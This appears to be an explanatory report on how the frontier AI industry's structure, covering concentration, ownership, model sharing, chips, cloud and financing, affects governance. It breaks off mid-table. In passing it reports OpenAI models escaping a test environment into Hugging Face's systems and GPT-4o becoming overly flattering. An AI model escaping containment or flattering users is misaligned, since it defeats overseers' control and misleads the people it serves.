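# How the structure of the AI industry affects the governance of general AI

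## What is the frontier AI industry, and why might its structure affect governance?

The frontier AI industry consists of the organisations that train the most capable AI models, the firms that supply them with chips, data centres and data, and the firms that build products on the models. These models are called frontier models, and the companies and public bodies that train them are called frontier developers. According to *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the AI research group Epoch AI, "a handful of companies and research labs" develop the world's most powerful systems.

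Governance means the laws, agreements, company rules and norms that steer how people build and use general AI. The structure of an industry is the number of firms in it, who owns them, and the terms on which they sell or share their products. Structure can affect governance even when the technology stays the same. For example, a single developer would face no pressure from rivals to rush out an unsafe model, but governments would have no other supplier to turn to.

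### The layers of the industry

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data, models and applications.

Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips. Nvidia and AMD design them for sale, while Google and Amazon also design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The chips go into data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies that rent out computing time. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Data firms such as Scale AI and Mercor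 prepare the data used to train models. Model developers use this compute and data to build large general models, and application companies turn the models into chatbots, coding tools and office software.

Some layers of the industry are much more concentrated than others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares them on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. ASML's machines score 10,000, the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory 8,100, and the memory itself 4,174. Cloud services score only 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150, equivalent to about seven and nearly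 nine equal-sized firms respectively. The figure for frontier models needs care, for reasons given below.

The layers overlap because the biggest firms keep expanding across them, which economists call vertical integration. Frost and colleagues read the annual filings of the large listed American AI companies and found that each worked in about two layers in the early 2000s and now works in three or four. This expansion can make a company's suppliers its competitors too. Anthropic, for example, rents compute from Google and SpaceX, which both train models that compete with Anthropic's. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the industry as a network. Its links between about 9,700 organisations were extracted from more than 13,000 public documents, so it cannot capture private deals.

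### The leading developers in December 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are standalone companies whose main business is AI. Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside Google. Meta Superintelligence Labs is a division of Meta, the social media company. SpaceXAI is the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which acquired his earlier AI firm, xAI.

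Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five was using at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, millions of H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Where the compute comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent company |
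| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own or its parent's |

The ranking has probably shifted since. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Compute also does not translate directly into better models. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Meta and Musk's unit as gaining ground but still behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A Meta employee told Axios much the same.

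The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, a retail and cloud group, and two companies that specialise in AI models, DeepSeek and Z.ai. All three have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Number, ownership and sharing

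Counting the developers is difficult. Akimitsu's score of 1,150 for models is based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. In July 2026 the largest provider there had 19% of the traffic, and Chinese open-weight models had about 66%. These shares fit poorly with the revenue figures, probably because OpenRouter records only the requests that pass through it, and its customers are people who shop around. The score is therefore decent evidence that buyers have a choice of usable models, but poor evidence of how many organisations could train the strongest one, which is the number that matters for most questions of safety. The score also depends on what is counted. When Akimitsu groups frontier models by the developer's country, it passes 5,500, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares.

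Who owns and controls AI developers is a separate issue from how many developers there are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar amounts of compute, but OpenAI has to fund it through customers and investors, while DeepMind has a parent company with advertising and cloud businesses and its own reasons to hurry or wait. What a developer does under pressure may depend on who appoints its leaders and who can overrule them.

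Developers also differ in how they share their models. A developer can publish the weights, sell access while keeping the weights secret, limit access to a few approved customers, or use a model only inside the company (internal deployment). These choices can change even when the number of developers and their ownership do not. Suppose mergers cut the field from five developers to two. Thousands of organisations could still run models close to the frontier if both developers published their weights, but if both kept their best models in-house, two boards of directors would decide who benefited from them.

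### Four channels from structure to outcomes

Industry structure affects safety and political power only by changing what developers, governments and other people have reason to do or are able to do. It does this in four main ways.

The industry's structure affects how much incentive developers have to take care. A developer bears only part of the harm that its models can cause. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Cen and colleagues' dataset holds 35 documents on the incident. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, argues that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the economy, yet would never pay for a catastrophe that killed everyone. A monopolist would have the same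 weak incentive, but competition adds the fear that a rival will win the prize while a developer is still testing. The Hugging Face incident illustrates how harm can fall on others, but it does not show that competition caused that harm.

Structure also affects whether developers can coordinate. A small group of firms can negotiate and monitor one another in a way that hundreds cannot. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international treaties could focus on five to ten companies, because frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that the leaders of four frontier laboratories have responded to a call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Four laboratories are few enough to negotiate, but this group leaves out developers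 whose models are good enough to take customers from anyone who slows down.

The industry's structure also affects governments' bargaining power. Cen and colleagues scored organisations by how far upstream they sit, that is, how much they supply to others compared with what they receive. TSMC scored highest, at 1.60, while US federal agencies (−0.70) and the US military (−0.67) were near the bottom. A government that relies on a technology it cannot make depends on the terms of supply, and it has less bargaining power with one supplier than with five. The scores show only part of the relationship, however, because they leave out regulation. States control land, power and permits, which every developer needs. The same dataset records, for example, that xAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove the temporary turbines it had been running there.

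The last way the industry's structure may affect governance is through the spread of capability across society. By Epoch AI's measure, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 performs cybersecurity tasks about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore use it to repair or attack software about as well as the best models could last spring. Axios reported that the leading laboratories meanwhile had systems too sensitive to release. The gap between what these laboratories and users of open models can do partly results from how the industry shares its models.

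Policy is difficult because a single change in structure acts through all four channels at once, often in opposite directions. Merging the leading developers would reduce the pressure to cut corners and leave fewer parties to any agreement. But the government would then have to deal with a single, much stronger company, and fewer people would decide who may use the best systems. Publishing model weights spreads capability and weakens any one company's hold on its customers, but it also increases the number of parties that an agreement to slow down would have to cover. Whether a change helps depends on the size of these effects, which is much of what economists, antitrust scholars and safety researchers disagree about.

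### Why generality raises the stakes

Most industries raise some version of these issues, but AI differs because its products are becoming general. A narrow AI system does one kind of task, sometimes far better than any person. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) gives the example of Google's search engine, which has been better than any human at recalling facts for a decade or more, though nobody calls it generally intelligent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The exact threshold is disputed, and developers have an interest in where it is set. OpenAI's definition refers to "most economically valuable work" and Google's to most cognitive tasks, while leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss tied the term to $100 billion in profits in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. Many academic definitions instead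 stress the ability to learn and adapt in unfamiliar conditions. The argument about industry structure does not depend on which definition is right, because it gradually becomes stronger as models handle more kinds of work.

A company with the best software for planning delivery routes has an edge in delivery, a kind of advantage competition law has long dealt with, but a company with the best general model has an edge in every business where thinking is a large part of the cost. It can enter those markets itself or sell to everyone in them, as OpenAI does when IBM builds its models into the platform that IBM's consultants use with clients. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find fierce competition among model developers but also large economies of scale and scope, which favour big firms with many uses for one model. They warn that as AI becomes more transformative,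 concentration in this one market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. Entering a market is still easier than winning it, partly because customers such as hospitals and banks buy from firms they trust. Fletcher and Khan's main caution about claims of generality is that a model that excels on well-defined tests can still fail at messy real work.

Unlike a route planner, a general model can also help to build its successor. This report uses "AI research feedback" to mean that AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems by doing part of the research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Usage alone is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes. But if the speedup is large, a developer's best model is worth most to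 the developer itself, before any customer has access to it. A leading developer could then extend its lead privately, with no change in market shares, prices or the other things that competition authorities measure. In 2025, OpenAI already devoted roughly half of its compute to research and training rather than to serving users.

### How the question entered AI governance research

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out the first broad agenda for the subject. GovAI, the Oxford research centre that Allan Dafoe directed, described the field at the time as "in its infancy" (GovAI, 2018). The agenda's abstract lists "an oligopolistic global market structure" among the extreme challenges that AI might bring, alongside totalitarianism and a race that sacrifices safety.

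The reasoning behind that phrase is economic. AI services cost a lot to develop and little to supply, and better services attract customers, whose data improve the services further. If the trend persisted, Dafoe wrote, a few firms might capture most of the value from AI worldwide, and countries without such firms would scramble to build or protect national champions. He discusses safety in a different chapter, where the worry is that competitors with much to gain from being ahead will be too incautious. Dafoe asks whether a race grows more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but leaves the answer open and cites an economic model in which racing is most intense when the competitors are far apart. He concludes that if close races are more dangerous, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. In 2018 that was largely hypothetical, because researchers still published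 most basic work on AI.

The agenda covered number, state control and openness, but mostly as questions and under separate headings. It discussed firms mainly in terms of wealth, and races mainly as being between states. Research on the link between them came slowly. Six years later, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, still wrote that there had been "little discussion" of the industry's organisation, and they proposed using the tools of antimonopoly law on its concentrated layers. Akimitsu has since objected that most of the attention goes to the wrong place, because model developers are the least concentrated part of the chain and the bottlenecks lie among their suppliers, often beyond the reach of any one country's antitrust law. That objection is persuasive about the present, but it leaves open whether the model layer will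 stay as crowded as it is.

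## Will frontier AI end up with one developer, a few or many?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms. Competition in such a market tends not to last, because the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost and can undercut the rest.

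Frontier AI looks like a candidate for natural monopoly because training a model is expensive and answering each query is cheap. Two firms that share the market must each pay for training, while a single firm would pay only once. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses rough figures of $1 billion to train OpenAI's GPT-5 and $5 billion to run its models for users. At those prices, one firm could serve the users for $6 billion and two firms could do it for $7 billion, about 17% more. But OpenAI spends far more on development than the price of one training run, and development took about half of its compute in 2025. If its fixed costs were also $5 billion, one firm would spend $10 billion and two would spend $15 billion, 50% more.

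The formula assumes that the cost of serving an extra query never rises. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could, which would end the natural monopoly. A trained model has no such capacity limit, because its developer can copy it onto any number of machines. But the developer needs chips to run those copies, and if it cannot get enough, it has to leave customers to its rivals.

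### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra find economies of both scale and scope, which follow from this cost structure. A developer that has paid for one general model can adapt it to copy-editing, travel planning, code checking and health advice at a small extra cost for each. A firm that enters only one of these businesses has to compete with a rival that has spread the cost of its model over all of them.

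Fixed costs have also grown quickly. In the data Korinek and Vipra use, spending on compute for frontier training roughly tripled each year, so a market of constant size could support fewer and fewer developers. The market is growing too, and they say it is unclear whether it will grow faster than fixed costs. As a rough illustration, OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of $13 billion, minus $5 billion in running costs, leaves $8 billion for development. That would pay for eight developers with fixed costs of $1 billion each, but only one with fixed costs of $5 billion, and eight competitors would probably cut prices and earn less in total. Investors have so far covered the shortfall between developers' revenue and their costs, so the number of frontier developers depends partly on how long investors keep doing so.

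Talent is also scarce. Researchers want to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so an entrant must pay more to hire them away from the leaders. The share of AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people at universities to teach the next generation. Large technology companies also hold emails, videos and search records that an entrant cannot get, while the public web is becoming less open. In one study cited by Korinek and Vipra, 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software.

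Having many users can also help a developer stay ahead. A popular chatbot collects more conversations, its developer uses them to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra give this loop only modest weight because conversations with users are not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such a loop can favour firms that are behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. They put more weight on customers' inertia, which makes it hard for a slightly better rival to win them.

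They fear that these forces will tip the market, as happened with digital platforms in the 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others. The losses eventually drove most of them out, and the few left could charge monopoly prices. Korinek and Vipra saw early signs of this in AI in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid it $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with two other startups.

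The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman also trace concentration to the technology itself, but they look for it across the whole supply chain. In the LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman argues that "AI" is too vague a term for discussing competition. On this approach, having many model developers offers less protection than it seems to, because they may all depend on the same few suppliers.

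### Fierce competition in 2024

The market did not move towards monopoly. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which means that users preferred its answer about 55% of the time. xAI, which Elon Musk had founded only in March 2023, was third. Anthropic was fourth, and users preferred OpenAI's answer to its model's about 58% of the time.

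Prices fell just as fast. OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times in under twenty months and cut the price of its output by 92%. Many observers thought the leading laboratories barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

This is strong evidence of rivalry, but it is little help in predicting how many developers will remain. Prices that only cover running costs leave nothing to pay for training, so a natural monopoly would also go through fierce competition before the other developers were forced out. OpenAI also still had a large lead in users and revenue, even though its competitors' models were similar.

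Goldstein and Salib point out that Google was the obvious future monopolist in 2017. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had more money and data centres than any startup. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. This is strong evidence against the idea that the biggest firm wins automatically, but weaker evidence that anyone can enter, because both startups relied on large investments from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

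### Can followers keep the market open?

Goldstein and Salib base their main argument on fast followers. In their view, training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but a fast follower can train an equally good one cheaply six months later. A leader can charge high prices only for things that no cheaper model can do yet, and the range of such things keeps shrinking. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so a competitor could build a second line a few years after the first for a fraction of the price.

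The eight-month halving time comes from an estimate by Epoch AI of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. At that rate alone, matching a $1 billion training run six months later would still cost about $590 million. Goldstein and Salib's best example spans 21 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after spending over $100 million on training, and DeepSeek published its stronger V3 model in late 2024, after a training run that cost just over $5 million. The trend would have brought GPT-4's cost down to about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek's run cost about a third of what the trend predicted. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the run. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

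A follower can save more by accepting a slightly weaker model. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05, so each further gain takes a multiple of the compute used so far. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have an error only about 12% higher. But this finding applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and Goldstein and Salib themselves argue that another kind of training now matters more. It is also unclear how much a 12% difference in error is worth to a customer.

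Evidence on where past gains came from is more favorable to followers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public data and public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Because both were public, any developer could use them. But the largest runs in the study were far smaller than frontier runs, and the leading laboratories publish much less than they did before ChatGPT. If the best data and recipes are now private, followers will have to rediscover them.

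Followers with little compute may also gain less from the same discovery. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that greatly help large training runs but barely help small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If progress comes from such innovations, its average rate would overstate what a small developer can achieve.

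In March, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) went much further than Goldstein and Salib, arguing that open models had reached frontier performance and that large-scale pretraining gave nobody a lasting advantage. Its best evidence was that OpenAI had used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and had still produced a better model. OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply over the following months, which soon weakened that argument.

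### What replaces user data

Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with social media. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Engineers build virtual environments that supply the problems and check the results. User data are therefore nearly irrelevant, and training on too much of them can do harm. In 2025, OpenAI found that training on users' reactions had made GPT-4o too flattering.

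This is a good reply to the claim that the most popular product will automatically become the best. It differs less from Korinek and Vipra's view than it seems to, though, since they had already said that network effects play a significantly smaller role in AI than in platforms. Environments also bring back economies of scale, because a developer pays to build an environment once and then benefits from it in every copy of the model. The cost therefore belongs in F. User data may also become important again. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. They doubt that the amount of such data alone would decide who wins, but they do not rule it out.

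A simpler argument for several survivors is that the products differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one for code and the other for mathematics, and many will pay for both. Even a model that was cheaper and better on average would not win all of these customers. This supports a market with a few developers more than one with many, because each developer still has to pay the fixed costs.

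### What the argument leaves out

Goldstein and Salib set aside chips and cloud computing because, they say, these markets are older and better studied, and the effects of vertical integration are hard to predict. They note that integration can increase competition as well as reduce it, as when Google's move into chips gave Nvidia a competitor. Leaving these markets out is reasonable if the only question is whether training models tends towards monopoly, but less so for predicting how many developers there will be. A follower with excellent methods still needs hardware, often from companies that also sell their own models. Goldstein and Salib accept that a firm elsewhere in the supply chain might gain market power and keep most of the benefits.

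Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power would be welcome. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, studied how the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages firms to innovate. Goldstein and Salib interpret this work to mean that innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to keep them under pressure but not so much that they cannot profit. About four firms at the frontier, with cheap followers close behind, might be near the ideal. If so, regulating developers like electricity companies would be a mistake, because officials would have to choose between technical approaches that experts disagree about.

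Nobody has measured the ideal number of firms, so the claim that four is close to it is a guess. The argument also counts faster innovation as a gain. Goldstein and Salib say in a footnote that they are very sympathetic to the worry that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival, and to the view that slower progress would give people time to reduce the risk. But they treat this as unrelated to market power. The two are hard to separate in practice, because governments that wanted a developer to slow down would have to reduce the profits it earns by moving faster.

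This argument is in tension with the one about followers. If competitors catch up after six months, a $1 billion training run has to earn about $170 million a month above running costs to pay for itself before they do. As runs become more expensive, fewer companies can expect to recover the cost in time. Fast following could therefore leave dozens of suppliers a little behind the frontier and only one or two at it. Customers who want cheap and capable AI would be well served, but the dangers from the most advanced systems would depend on those one or two suppliers.

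The leading AI companies would still be large if they competed with one another. Goldstein and Salib describe a world in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion and keep about 1% as profit. These companies are immensely powerful even though none of them has market power in the economic sense.

### Does AI research feedback leave followers behind?

Fast following works only if followers can keep up with the leader's rate of progress. Korinek and Vipra argue that followers could fall behind if AI speeds up AI research. The laboratory with the best internal model would then pull further ahead until it dominated the market, as long as further progress did not become harder too quickly. When they wrote this in 2024, they had little evidence beyond Google's announcement that AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code.

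Two years later the evidence is better but has large gaps. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Such tasks have clear goals, which much of the work of running a company or choosing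 a research direction lacks.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this measure, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave only 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very unsure.

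The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The thread points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Few people attributed that speedup to AI research assistants, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's single doubling, in late 2025, looks much the same and may have come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, the data show a technique spreading from one developer to another, as Goldstein and Salib would expect. This explanation is not conclusive, because METR also saw internal evidence that the public has not seen.

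Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The company evidently believes that it knows things its competitors do not and could use. A follower can copy a released model's abilities by studying its behaviour, but it learns much less about how the developer achieved them.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

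In November, by contrast, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to each word or word fragment that came next.

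In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with a colleague to fit a trend to 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

A sudden change like this could be a sign of research feedback, but it could also have a more ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems, so two years of ordinary human research reached its models at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March in similar terms. The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed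 little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, even though the later model was much more capable. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts that it is.

A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean a sevenfold change in what a model can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Broader capability indices show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively attribute this mismatch to differences in how well models use the chance to write longer answers.

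If gw is right, OpenAI's jump poses no special problem for followers with enough compute, because they can work through the same delayed improvements. It would still hurt followers without much compute. If AI assistance caused the jump, the developer with the best assistant has a growing advantage. The published losses are compatible with both explanations.

### How far behind the followers are

If AI progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a follower six months behind trails the leader by about 7 points. If the pace doubled and the follower still took six months to copy each advance, the gap would soon grow to about 14 points.

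But the lag might not stay constant. The table shows what happens over one year if a follower starts 7 points behind and the leader's pace doubles.

| What the follower does | Gap after one year | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its own pace at the same time | 7 points | 3 months |
| Copies each advance six months later | 14 points | 6 months |
| Continues at 14 points a year | 21 points | 9 months |

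The top row is possible because followers can also use AI research assistants, including ones they rent from the leaders. In the bottom row, the leader keeps its best assistants to itself. The number of developers depends more on which row is closest to reality than on the leader's speed.

There is little recent data on how many months open models lag behind the frontier. Goldstein and Salib's six-month figure comes from a magazine article published in November 2024, as the shift to reasoning models was beginning. The newest figure, Epoch AI's six to seven months for GLM-5.3, covers only cybersecurity tasks. Together, the two figures suggest that the lag may have barely changed. If that is true of other models and tasks, open models have fallen further behind in ability, because progress at the frontier has sped up. But results for one model in one field are not enough to establish this.

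Comparisons of released models also miss unreleased ones. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than any model it sells. A trailing developer could match every public model on schedule and still be falling further behind the systems that the leading developers use to do their research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and produces better models. This loop is limited if experiments need more chips than a developer has. If AI labour has already doubled a developer's speed, as he takes METR's findings to show, compute cannot be as tight a limit as some economists have argued. But he thinks it could become one later. Thousands of AI systems capable of excellent research would then not have enough chips for their experiments, and the advantage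 would go to whoever had the most chips, which several companies have in large numbers.

The evidence so far favors a few developers at the frontier over one. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on the public index after OpenAI had led for some time, which should not happen if a lead reliably grows. But the feedback METR describes is recent, and it may be strong enough by 2027 to keep the leader ahead, even though it was too weak to do so for OpenAI in 2025. The argument for fast followers applies to models that are good enough for most customers. It is a much weaker guide to who will have the strongest system if AI does most of the research.

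### General capability from many linked systems

All of this assumes that general AI will be a product that one developer trains, but it might instead emerge from many specialised systems working together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a version of this idea, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He imagined a growing collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, including developing new services. Together, they could do anything a single general agent could, even though none of them would be such an agent.

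*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to the AI agents that companies now sell. Agents with different skills and tools can hand tasks to one another, so a network of them might reach general capability before any single model does, an outcome the paper calls patchwork AGI. One reason to expect this is that using the most powerful general model for every small job wastes money when a cheaper specialist would do. Grogan makes the related claim that intelligence is increasingly "a property of the system, not the model".

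In such a world, counting the organisations that can train a frontier model would no longer show who controls general AI. Hundreds of firms could supply the parts, and no company would need to pay the full fixed cost of a general system. A natural monopoly could still form in the marketplace where agents find one another, make payments and check whom they are dealing with. Agents need these services, and each becomes more useful as more agents join it. Goldstein and Salib agree with Korinek and Vipra that such network effects are weak for models themselves. The company that ran the marketplace could end up with more power than the companies that trained the agents.

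The variety might also be superficial. A thousand specialised agents may be copies of two or three general models with different instructions, because economies of scope make it cheaper to adapt a general model than to train a specialist. The leading developers have bet on this outcome, and their models have so far grown more general with each generation. Whether a network of agents spreads power among many organisations therefore depends on how many models it runs on, and on whether its users can switch models when a supplier raises its prices or cuts them off.

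## Who controls the chips, data centres and money that developers need?

Every frontier developer has to buy an enormous amount of computing, and most of the money goes to a small number of suppliers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected models in 2025 and 2026 to cost $5 billion to $10 billion. His estimate appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

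### The supply chain behind a training run

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips that work in parallel and constantly exchange results, so the data centre needs special networking and cooling. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic rent such capacity from about six major suppliers. Ownership is even more concentrated, since five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

The data centre also needs electricity. The world has thousands of power companies, but a site can often buy from only one, so global market shares are a poor measure of a developer's choice of supplier. A developer can generate its own power, as xAI did with its turbines in Mississippi. The Dutch machine maker ASML warns in the *Strategic report* of its annual report for 2025 that the world's electricity supply will not grow fast enough over the next ten years if the energy demand of leading models stays on its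 current path.

Switching between the four main chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) is hard because the software that controls one company's chips usually does not work on another's. Nvidia's software, CUDA, had four million developers by 2023. When the FTC staff wrote their report, Google's and Amazon's chips were also available only through their own clouds, so a developer that had built its models around those chips could not switch cloud providers without switching chips.

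TSMC manufactures most of these chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. These figures cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones for televisions, so TSMC's share of AI processors is probably higher. Demand for AI chips helped fill all of TSMC's capacity in two of its most advanced manufacturing processes, so even well-funded developers have to wait for chips.

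TSMC may soon have more competition. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both began selling newest-generation chips in early 2026, some months before TSMC's first was due. Those chips were processors for laptops and phones, but Zeng (2026) reports in *Foundry 2.0* that Samsung has also won orders for an Nvidia AI chip. For now, TSMC remains the main manufacturer for frontier developers, with Intel and Samsung as plausible alternatives.

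All manufacturers of the most advanced chips depend on ASML, whose most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML's market share is 100% for EUV machines and about 83% for chip-printing machines of all kinds, according to *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* from Tom's Hardware. ASML shipped only 48 EUV machines in 2025 and ended the year with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, more than a year's sales.

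### How cloud companies finance developers

Few investors can provide the billions that a frontier developer needs, and several of them also sell computing power. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about three partnerships. Its staff reported a year later, without judging whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The table gives the sums that were public at the time.

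| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's promised spending on that company's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no exact figure public |
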